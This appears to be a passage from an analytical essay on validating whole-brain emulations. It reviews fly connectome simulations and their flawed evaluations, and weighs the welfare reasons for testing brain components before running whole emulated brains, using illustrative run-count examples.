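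Eon Systems' *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026) gives a more modest account. The team combined the brain model of Shiu, who now works at Eon, with the fly motion-vision model and an existing simulated body with 87 joints. The brain and body exchange information every 15 milliseconds. A real fly has more than 1,000 descending neurons, which carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord. Eon used only a few of them, such as DNa01 and DNa02 for steering and oDN1 for speed. Separate controllers, trained to imitate real flies, turned these signals into leg movements. The team set by hand how strongly each neuron affected the body. They described the visual input as "decorative" because it had little influence on behaviour.

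The lifelike walking is therefore evidence about the controllers, not the brain. The neuroscientist Srinivas Turaga says in The Transmitter's *‘Digital sphinx’ raises questions about connectome models* that any random network connected to the body this way might produce a walking fly, and Shiu told the magazine that Eon's fly is "not a full blown copy". The brain model does influence when the fly turns, grooms itself or eats. But Shiu and colleagues had already tested its feeding and grooming circuits without a body, so adding one did little to validate the model further.

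### Flies that play video games

On September 3, 2026, Google and the Janelia research campus published the connectome of a male fly's brain and nerve cord (Google Research's *A connectomics milestone*). Within days, programmers were connecting it to video games. In one project, described by Gizmodo, each frame of the shooting game Doom stimulated sensory neurons, and the network's activity operated the controls. Another used it to play Super Mario 64, and Mario jumped and repeatedly bumped into walls.

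The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault looked for the source code behind such projects and reports in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) that most of those with code available did not complete the loop from sensation to movement. The virtual fly in the title plays a game of slicing blocks in time to music. Its creator had trained it so heavily on one track that it couldn't play others, and it made little use of what it saw. Some other projects added a flexible trained controller or trained the connectome model itself, which in Mineault's view left the connectome "beside the point".

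Training can still show whether the wiring is useful. In *Whole-Brain Connectomic Graph Model Enables Whole-Body Locomotion Control in Fruit Fly*, Jin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) trained a controller with the structure of the fly's connectome, and it learned to move a simulated body from less experience than the networks they compared it with. But even if this structure helps a network learn to walk, the trained network may not work like the fly's brain.

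### Navigation that depended on one number

Minnick and colleagues simulated the 172,433 neurons of a female fly's brain and nerve cord without any training, using Shiu's published parameters. They put 20 virtual flies through nine arenas that contained 32 odour sources behind walls, and the flies found 95% of the sources. When the team rewired the network but kept each neuron's number of connections, the flies found only 18%. When the team disconnected the senses and replayed the intact flies' leg commands from a slightly rotated starting position, the flies found 2%.

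This looks like strong evidence that the real wiring can navigate. However, a rule written by the team converted the network's activity into turns, roughly as follows:

turn = k × V × (odour on the left − odour on the right)

The network supplied V, a number for how attractive the odour is, but didn't compute the difference between left and right. The team calculated V from the output of the mushroom body, a brain region for smell and learning. V was 1.41 with the real wiring and 0.11 with the shuffled wiring.

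Muñoz Arias rebuilt the experiment and tested the rule separately. The average number of sources that each fly reached, out of 32, was:

| Condition | Minnick and colleagues | Muñoz Arias |
|---|---|---|
| Real wiring | 30.25 | 22.8 |
| Shuffled wiring | 5.8 | 6.2 |
| Mushroom body disabled | 3.45 | 2.7 |
| Random walk | 2.2 | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, odour rule off | not tested | 1.9 |
| Real wiring, V fixed at 1 | not tested | 23.5 |
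| Shuffled wiring, V fixed at 1 | not tested | 22.9 |
| Mushroom body disabled, V fixed at 1 | not tested | 24.8 |

The rebuilt flies found fewer sources, probably because Muñoz Arias had to fill gaps in the published description, but the pattern was the same. Without the rule, the real wiring did no better than a random walk, and with V fixed, it did no better than the shuffled or damaged versions. Minnick and colleagues had restored navigation by fixing V at 1.44 and acknowledged that the connectome might not compute the turn. The test therefore mainly checked whether V was large enough, although it appeared to involve the whole nervous system.

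The navigation test also missed a serious error inside the mushroom body. In a real fly, an odour activates 5–10% of the Kenyon cells, the region's main neurons. In the model it activated 68%, and two different odours most strongly activated almost the same cells. The virtual flies found nearly every odour source even though their brains could barely tell odours apart. The team found the error by testing the smell pathway without the body. Reducing the strength of one class of synapses to 15% brought the activity close to normal.

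Behaviour can reveal the same error if the experiment includes the right comparison. Minnick and colleagues trained the flies by pairing an odour with a punishment signal, and the flies learned to avoid it, as real ones do. But they also avoided the odour when the punishment had come without it, because their Kenyon cells were active with or without the odour. After the correction to the synapses, only paired training made them avoid the odour.

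### Is random wiring a fair comparison?

Researchers often compare a connectome with shuffled versions to test whether the exact wiring matters. The answer depends on which behaviour they measure. Guan, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *How much of fly walking is written in the wiring?*, simulated the leg circuits of two male flies and rewired each in 30 ways. For one fly, nine of the rewired networks were at least as rhythmic as the original, and for the other, 14 were. This supports eLife's reviewers, who suspected that rhythm is easy to produce.

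Testing the coordination of opposing muscles gave a clearer result. To straighten a leg joint, a fly has to relax the muscle that bends it while tightening the one that straightens it. Guan and colleagues scored how well the nerve signals to opposing muscles alternated, with 1 for perfect alternation and negative scores for muscles active together. The real networks scored 0.31 and 0.17, while the best rewired ones scored 0.14 and 0.08. The real networks' scores are well short of 1, but the difference shows that a test of coordination can reject wrong wiring that a test of rhythm would accept.

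The method of shuffling matters too. Park (2026), in *Null-model treatment of the sensory-motor boundary changes an evolutionary connectome comparison*, found that networks shuffled by two standard methods sent more than 10% of the output from smell neurons directly to motor pathways, compared with 0.012% in the fly. When Park added similar shortcuts to the real wiring, virtual animals using it got better at finding food. A shuffled network can therefore beat the real one at a simple task because of shortcuts that are nearly absent in the fly.

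Comparing the real network with only a few shuffled ones can also mislead. With five shuffled networks, the real one has a two-in-six chance of getting the highest or lowest score even if the wiring makes no difference. Muñoz Arias therefore looked for results that held across several kinds of shuffling and in both a male and a female connectome.

### Finding the fault

When a whole-brain model fails a test, modellers still have to find out which parts are wrong, and the failure may give them little help. Suppose a model has 100 components, each with an independent 95% chance of being right, and the model fails if any component is wrong. The chance that all of them are right is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%, so the model will almost certainly fail. That failure raises the probability that any particular component is wrong only from 5% to 5.03%.

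In *The cyborg fly*, Muñoz Arias connected both a male and a female nervous system to simulated bodies. The wiring produced some reflexes, and in a simplified version of the model it also produced rhythms in individual legs, but neither virtual fly could walk on six legs. Muñoz Arias gives three possible reasons. The number of synapses may be a poor guide to the strength of a connection, the model may lack necessary neuromodulation and electrical synapses, or the body may not move like a fly's. The failure to walk doesn't show which of these explanations is right.

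Minnick and colleagues had more success finding faults when they tested 15 pathways separately, outside the body. One pathway triggers an emergency take-off when an object approaches. Visual neurons activated the giant fibre, a large descending neuron, but the giant fibre couldn't activate the motor neuron for jumping. This connection has only 13 chemical synapses across both sides of the body, but about 160 are needed for a single spike to pass. Real flies also have an electrical connection there, which the connectome doesn't record. When the team added the equivalent of 208 chemical synapses on each side, the motor neuron fired after every giant fibre spike.

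The pathway tests also helped explain why some steering neurons turned the virtual fly the wrong way. In an otherwise silent network, activating DNa01 on one side turned the body towards the other side. When the network had ongoing activity, activating DNa01 lowered the activity of the legs on its own side, and the body turned correctly. DNa01 needed input from outside its pathway, as the objection to component testing predicts, but a simple stand-in for that input, steady random firing in the smell receptors, was enough to correct the turn.

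Joining the parts can still reveal problems that separate tests miss. When Muñoz Arias switched on all the senses together, a rotating drum intended to test steering also triggered the male fly's escape signal in 18 of 20 runs. The signal was probably a false alarm, and the earlier tests of steering and escape hadn't covered that combination. But finding the cause would require tracing the signal from the eyes to the escape neurons, which means testing the parts again.

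### Testing activity, behaviour and perturbation together

Zanichelli and colleagues call for evaluations that test a model's predictions of neural activity, its behaviour in a body and its responses to controlled perturbations together. A model that passes one kind of test for the wrong reason may then fail another. The digital sphinx walks like a fly, but most of its neurons have no counterpart in a fly's brain, so their activity could not match a fly's. Minnick's virtual fly finds odours, but recording its Kenyon cells would show that far too many are active.

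Perturbation tests can be especially convincing when nobody knows the answer beforehand. The Kempner Institute's *Searching for Links Between Brain and Behavior in the Fruit Fly* describes a model that Gizem Özdil and colleagues built from the connectome to study how flies coordinate grooming. One of its main predictions concerned a type of inhibitory neuron. When the researchers activated those neurons in living flies, the flies stopped grooming almost immediately.

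Comparing the activity of particular neurons, or the effects of switching them on, tests components even if the rest of the model is running. The combined evaluation therefore still includes component tests. Its main obstacle is data, because researchers can map a brain's wiring much more completely than they can record its activity. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend starting with worms, larval zebrafish and flies, and collecting the wiring, molecular details and activity from the same individual. Modellers could then check the parts and the whole against the same animal.

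## Does the argument rule out building components first for welfare reasons?

To test a whole-brain emulation, modellers have to run it, and an emulation accurate enough to be worth testing might be able to suffer. Testing components first would let modellers correct as many mistakes as they could in isolated circuits before running a whole brain. The welfare case for this order rests on the assumption that an isolated circuit is less likely to suffer than a whole brain. Philosophers dispute this, since some theories of consciousness allow for experience in very small systems.

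If nobody can validate an isolated circuit, building components first may achieve little, because modellers would still have to find most of their mistakes by running the whole brain. But even inconclusive component tests could reduce suffering by catching some of those mistakes, as long as they catch enough to justify running them.

### Treating an emulation like the original

In *Ethics of brain emulations* (2014), Sandberg proposed judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. Sandberg doubts that anyone will find an easy way to prove whether software can suffer. The safe course, as BioEdge reports, is therefore to assume that an emulation might have every mental property of the original and to treat it just as well. At a workshop described in Foresight Institute's *2023 Whole Brain Emulation Workshop*, the philosopher Robert Long likewise presented whole-brain emulations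 as one of the easier cases for moral concern about AI, because they resemble humans so closely.

Sandberg's practical advice includes giving emulated animals virtual painkillers or building them without pain systems, according to Live Science's *Uploading the Mind*. In Ars Technica's *If software looks like a brain and acts like a brain*, Sandberg says virtual painkillers could work much better than real ones because a modeller can leave out the signals that correspond to pain.

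This advice is useful whichever order modellers choose, but a run without pain signals can't validate the circuits that process them. A painless run may also still be unpleasant. A frightened mouse suffers even if nothing hurts, and Sandberg lists a monotonous environment among his concerns.

Applying the same analogy to a component means comparing it with a piece of living tissue. In 2018, Farahany, Greely and 15 colleagues considered slices of human brain that surgeons had removed from patients. These slices receive no sensory input and can't communicate with other regions, so the group judged the possibility of consciousness "extremely remote". They took a similar view of brain organoids, small pieces of brain-like tissue grown from stem cells. The largest at the time were about 4 millimetres across.

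If a living brain slice needs little protection, an accurate model of it should need no more. This is a good reason to build components first. But slices seem to need little protection because they lack the rest of the brain, and testing them reveals less about how a circuit behaves in an animal for the same reason.

*Sims and Vulnerability* (Chomanski, 2022) describes the worry that researchers will create suffering by accident, either through engineering errors or because they can't tell when a system has become conscious. Responses range from Thomas Metzinger's proposal to ban research on artificial consciousness to John Basl's more modest ways of reducing the risk. Building components first is also a modest response, since it assumes that whole-brain runs will eventually happen and is meant to make them fewer and less faulty.

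Animal researchers have a set of rules called the three Rs: replace animals where possible, reduce the number used, and refine procedures to cause less distress. *The Interests of Digital Minds* suggests that something similar could guide research on digital creatures. By that standard, a component test is worthwhile if it replaces even a few whole-brain runs with something less likely to suffer.

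### What "infeasible" could mean

According to the case against component testing, building components first is infeasible. "Infeasible" could mean that component tests provide no evidence of fidelity, that they provide some evidence but not enough to validate the whole emulation, or that they are too expensive.

Component tests can detect faults if a faulty component is more likely to fail them than a sound one. Some tests don't meet this condition. For example, a model of cortex with no outside input may stay silent whether its wiring is right or wrong. But stimulating the rat cortex model distinguished two wiring diagrams whose activity had matched at rest, and testing single pathways in a virtual fly exposed a connection that was too weak to trigger a jump.

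Some faults almost certainly appear only when components interact, or only in conditions that nobody thought to test, so component tests can't fully validate an emulation. Zanichelli and colleagues value complete emulations partly for this reason, since modellers can use a mismatch between the emulation and the animal to identify which data they still lack.

This argument rules out a strict version of the proposal, which would forbid any whole-brain run until modellers had fully validated every component. They could never meet that condition, so the rule would amount to a permanent ban, and anyone who wants a ban should argue for one directly. The argument does not rule out a more modest version, under which modellers would test components as well as they reasonably can before joining them, because that version does not require component tests to find every problem.

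Component tests would not be worth doing if the money, time and animals they used outweighed the harm they prevented. One estimate of the money comes from a group at the Foresight workshop, which planned to emulate the simplest set of neurons it could find, measure how good the emulation was, and then move to more complex systems. The group chose to start small for engineering reasons. It estimated the cost at $550,000 with a partner laboratory, or just under $1 million plus building costs without one, and hoped to raise $2 million for the biological work. If testing each of 20 components also cost $2 million, the total would be $40 million. Whether that is too much depends on how many whole-brain runs the tests would prevent.

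*A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* argues that partial emulations will come long before whole ones, and that AI developers could use them to build more powerful and dangerous AI. This risk is separate from the welfare of emulations, but it would count against building components first if doing so prolonged the partial stage. However, the article also argues that no project can skip that stage, so early integration would create much of the same risk.

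### Counting whole-brain runs

An example with invented figures shows how much component tests might save. Suppose a brain model has 20 components, each with a 30% chance of containing a fault, so that six are faulty on average. Four more faults lie in how the components interact. Finding and fixing each fault in the assembled brain takes ten runs. If component tests catch a share c of the component faults, then

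whole-brain runs = 10 × [6 × (1 − c) + 4]

| Component faults caught beforehand | Component faults left | Interaction faults | Whole-brain runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 4 | 100 |
| 20% | 4.8 | 4 | 88 |
| 80% | 1.2 | 4 | 52 |
| All | 0 | 4 | 40 |

Good tests would prevent nearly half of the runs even though they couldn't find any interaction faults. Preventing 48 runs for $40 million would cost about $830,000 per run. That seems too much to avoid running an emulated fly for a few seconds, but perhaps not to avoid running an emulated person for a month.

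Testing components first avoids a smaller share of runs if most faults lie in the interactions. With 40 interaction faults instead of four, well-tested components would reduce the number of runs from 460 to 412, only about 10%. Nobody knows what proportion of faults would lie in the interactions for a mammal's brain. The fly models had serious faults inside single pathways, which is mildly encouraging, but those models were much simpler than an emulation would be.

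A component test can also do harm by failing a correct model. In the simulated zebrafish, even the exact equations did badly when the visual input was missing. A modeller who changed a correct component after such a failure would add a fault. On average, 14 of the 20 components are sound. If misleading tests led modellers to spoil a fifth of these, that would add 2.8 faults and 28 runs. If the tests also caught 20% of the real faults, 116 runs would remain, more than with no component testing. Testing would still be worth doing if it caught 80% of them, since that would leave 80 runs.

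This gives modellers a welfare reason to avoid crude tests of isolated components, or at least to check that a test resembles conditions in the animal before changing a component that failed it.

The component tests may carry some risk of suffering. If each component needs 50 test runs, modellers have to do 1,000 component runs to prevent 48 whole-brain runs. That reduces the total risk only if a component run is less than about 5% as risky as a whole-brain run. If the tests catch just 20% of the faults, the limit falls to 1.2%. A model of a small slice could easily be below both limits. It is much harder to be confident that this is true of a model of an entire hemisphere that receives the inputs of a waking brain.

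### Disordered minds

The count treats every run as equally bad, but a faulty brain might suffer more than a sound one. If modellers join 20 untested components, each with a 70% chance of being sound, the chance that all of them are sound is 0.7²⁰, or about 0.08%, so the first whole brain would almost certainly be defective. Tests that catch 80% of the faults in components would raise that chance to 29%, although faults in how the components interact would remain.

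Linssen and Koene warn that cheap, low-fidelity emulations might be prone to mental disorders, including kinds that don't occur in nature. They add that running an emulation for a long time at too low a fidelity could damage it. Gizmodo's *Would it be evil to build a functional brain* quotes a similar warning that the first conscious machines would have many defects and would "subjectively experience those deficits".

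Faults may also combine. Linssen and Koene point out that effects too small to notice individually can interact strongly. Reducing the number of faults from ten to five before the first run would cut the number of possible pairs from 45 to ten.

A badly broken brain may be less likely to suffer than a slightly broken one. Sandberg's principle makes an exception when there is evidence that an emulation lacks the animal's mental properties. One example in Ars Technica is internal electrical activity that looks nothing like the animal's. Activity like an epileptic seizure might also suggest that the emulation isn't conscious, though Sandberg considers that case closer to something worrying.

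Component tests could lose their welfare benefit if very faulty emulations feel nothing. Suppose a brain with more than five faults can only fall silent or have seizures, and has no experience. If modellers start with ten faults and remove them one at a time, the first 50 of their 100 runs involve no experience and the last 50 might. If component tests have already reduced the number of faults to about five, nearly all of the 52 runs might involve experience. The tests would save the modellers a lot of work but prevent almost no suffering.

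There may be no such threshold, because faults have different effects. A runaway loop would probably disrupt the whole brain, but a fault in how the brain registers fullness might leave an emulated mouse alert and permanently hungry. Modellers concerned about welfare should therefore start by testing those of the 20 components whose faults could leave a brain working but miserable, such as the circuits for pain, fear, hunger and thirst.

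### Do realistic surroundings bring the brain back?

Modellers can make a component test more informative by giving the component more realistic surroundings. They might simulate the regions that send it signals, then the regions that send signals to those, and so on. If they continue far enough, they will be running the whole-brain emulation they wanted to postpone.

Researchers who work with living tissue have the same problem. Farahany and Greely note that a substitute for the human brain becomes more ethically problematic the more it works like one. Science News' *Living brain tissue experiments raise new kinds of ethical questions* quotes neuroethicist Karen Rommelfanger making much the same point about the fidelity of brain models.

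Modellers can avoid this problem by testing a component on recorded inputs. The recording is a list of numbers from an animal that has already had whatever experiences it had, and modellers can play it to a component without running the brain that produced it. They can also use the same hour of recording in thousands of tests.

It is less certain that such a test is as harmless as a test on a slice. Recorded inputs should put an accurate component into roughly the states it would enter in a waking animal. If activity within one region were enough for experience, replaying the inputs would be riskier than feeding the component random noise. If experience requires regions to influence one another, the replay should be fairly safe, because no other region is running. Sandberg's analogy doesn't settle the matter, because a piece of waking cortex that runs on a recording has no counterpart among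 living things.

A recording also can't respond to what the component does. In the earlier example of a region with feedback, a 10% error in a replay test became 22% in the living brain. Modellers need surroundings that react to the component to find the larger error.

Those surroundings don't have to be a brain. In that example, the rest of the brain sent back half of the region's output, so a program that multiplies by 0.5 could take its place. The component would then show its full error of 22%, and the program would raise no welfare concerns.

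A realistic stand-in would need more than one number, because the returning signal depends on which neurons fired and when. Suppose a modeller uses ten patterns of activity to describe the region's output, another ten to describe its input, and 20 possible delays between them. The stand-in would then need 10 × 10 × 20 = 2,000 numbers for each state of the animal. Experimenters could estimate these by stimulating the region in living animals and recording the signals that return. The stand-in would be much simpler than a brain, but it would be reliable only for activity similar to what they had measured.

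How simple the stand-in for the rest of the brain can be depends on the component. The retina receives little feedback, so a recording or a film is enough. An early visual area might need a moderately complicated stand-in to reproduce the feedback that arrives in the later part of its response. For a region that constantly exchanges signals with many others, the stand-in would also have to remember earlier signals and combine them as the real regions do. Eventually the stand-in becomes a simplified brain, which raises the original worry again. The objection is therefore strong for the most interconnected regions and weak for the edges of the brain. Modellers could test the edges with realistic inputs and accept cruder tests for the rest.

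### The animals used in testing

In-place tests reduce the risk to emulations partly by using living animals, and there is much less doubt that a mouse can suffer than that an emulation can. If collecting good recordings took ten mice per component, testing 20 components would take 200 mice. In the example, those tests would prevent 48 whole-brain runs. Someone who follows Sandberg's principle and counts an emulated mouse as a mouse would conclude that the tests used about four living mice to spare each emulated one.

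That comparison is too harsh on building components first if the modellers needed the recordings anyway. They need data to fit the components, and testing a whole-brain emulation also requires data from animals. Only the additional animals count against building components first. Several components could share recordings from one mouse, and laboratories could share data. If the number of additional mice fell to 20, building components first would use fewer than one additional mouse for every two runs it prevented.

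The length of a run also matters. A brief run with virtual painkillers is probably much better for an emulated mouse than surgery and weeks in a laboratory are for a real one. In that case, modellers should prefer the whole-brain run to a component test that needs more animals, even though component tests usually come first.

Inverse's *Brain emulations pose three massive moral questions and a scarily practical one* describes a common justification for using animals now, that emulations could replace them in later experiments. But if emulated animals can suffer as much as real ones, this replacement reduces suffering only where researchers can protect the emulations better, for example with perfect pain relief.

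Tissue left over from surgery avoids some of these harms. At the Foresight workshop, David Dalrymple proposed checking results against human brain slices and organoids with human genomes. These could help validate models of cells and synapses without harming an animal, but they lack normal inputs, so they can't replace recordings from an awake brain.

### Joining a few regions at a time

Modellers could join two regions, correct the faults that appear, and then add a third, instead of going straight from isolated circuits to a complete brain. Suppose that two of the four interaction faults in the example each involve only two neighbouring regions. If separate tests caught 80% of the component faults and tests of joined pairs then caught both of these interaction faults, 3.2 faults would remain for the complete brain. Those would require 32 whole-brain runs, fewer than would be needed after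 perfect tests of separate components alone.

In a talk at the Foresight workshop, Koene stressed the need to limit cumulative errors and work iteratively. Adding one region at a time helps with both. When a fault appears after the modellers add a region, it probably involves that region or its new connections, so they have far fewer places to look than in a complete brain.

It is unclear when a group of regions becomes enough of a brain to suffer. Discover's *Artificial Brains May Pose a Startling Ethical Dilemma* reports that scientists can already link organoids representing different brain regions, and suggests that more sophisticated versions might have some "primitive" experience. Size is not a safe guide. CyberChild, an early simulation of an infant, had only 21 neurons in each region, but its many linked regions arguably made it more like an organism than much larger models are. Sandberg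 has cited it as a cause for concern.

Modellers might reduce the risk by leaving out the thalamus and brainstem until late. Cortex that surgeons had disconnected stayed in a sleep-like state in awake children, so a partial emulation without those regions might stay in a similar state. Farahany and Greely raise the related idea of using anaesthetics to keep the brains of animals with transplanted human brain cells in a coma-like state. They also suggest that researchers could set a limit on brain activity in advance.

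A virtual anaesthetic would let modellers run even a complete brain emulation and compare it with recordings from anaesthetised animals. The comparison could reveal missing connections or a runaway loop, but it couldn't validate the emulation's waking state, because anaesthesia changes how long activity lasts, as it did in mouse visual cortex.

### Starting with complete small brains

Zanichelli and colleagues call their plan to begin with worms, larval zebrafish and flies a "detail-first" strategy. Researchers would emulate these animals' whole nervous systems to learn which biological details matter, and could then infer how neurons work in larger brains, where recording every cell isn't possible. Zanichelli and colleagues recommend this order on scientific grounds and leave ethics aside.

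One approach is to integrate components early in small animals and proceed more carefully with mammals. Many people will find this easier to accept on welfare grounds because, as Ars Technica notes, laboratory rules place few restrictions on experiments with invertebrates. But those rules reflect custom as well as evidence, and zebrafish are vertebrates, so Sandberg's principle would still require some care.

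For the fly, modellers have already chosen early integration in practice, although their models fall well short of emulation, which makes suffering less likely.

Experience with small brains could help in two ways. If modellers learned to find each fault in five runs instead of ten, the 52 runs in the example would fall to 26. If they also became half as likely to build a faulty component, tests that caught 80% of component faults would leave an average of 0.6, and the total would fall to 23. The second improvement adds little because the four interaction faults would take 20 of those 23 runs.

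Not everything learned from emulating small brains would carry over to mammals. A worm's neurons rely unusually heavily on signals other than spikes, and none of these small animals has a cerebral cortex like a mammal's. Small brains can show that a method for building and testing emulations works, but faults specific to a mammal's cortex will appear only in models of mammals, so component tests would still be useful for those models.

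### Short and paused runs

Making each whole-brain run very short would also reduce the risk. A hundred one-second runs add up to 100 seconds of brain activity, while a single week-long run lasts 604,800 seconds. If the amount of possible suffering depends on how long an emulation runs, shortening the runs could matter far more than reducing their number from 100 to 52.

Short runs work well for finding fast faults. If each spike triggered an average of 1.05 further spikes in the next 4 milliseconds, activity would double about every 57 milliseconds, so a one-second run would be more than long enough to reveal the fault. Modellers could then pause the emulation, examine every neuron, correct the fault, and restart from an earlier state. They could begin with quiet rest or virtual anaesthesia before trying a waking state.

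Short whole-brain runs would miss slow faults. An error in how neurons replace their channels and receptors, for example, may have no visible effect in the first minute. *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful* describes a hypothetical emulation that behaves like a person for 30 seconds but gradually becomes less human, because its builders used machine learning to fill gaps in their knowledge of how neurons learn. Finding such a fault requires either long runs of the whole brain or long tests of the learning process in isolated components. Component tests may therefore be most valuable for slow processes, where they can replace long whole-brain runs that each carry a large risk.

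Sandberg suggests that restoring an emulation from a backup may be less bad than death, because the emulation loses only the memories formed since the backup. But Live Science reports his view that flawed scans could produce brain-damaged human emulations that researchers have a duty to look after. Switching them off may be wrong, and it is unclear whether researchers may store them while trying to build a better version. A one-second test of an emulated person could then create an obligation that lasts for years, which is a strong reason to find as many faults as possible before the first human run.

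An emulated person who ran for long enough could ask the researchers to stop. An emulated mouse couldn't, so the researchers would need an automatic rule that ended the run when activity in certain circuits suggested distress. Farahany and Greely caution that signs of consciousness in adults may not apply to animals or to experimental models of the brain. The rule would be least reliable in a faulty emulation, where a circuit that normally signals distress might fail to activate. Researchers would therefore have to validate the circuits that trigger the rule before relying on it in a whole-brain run.
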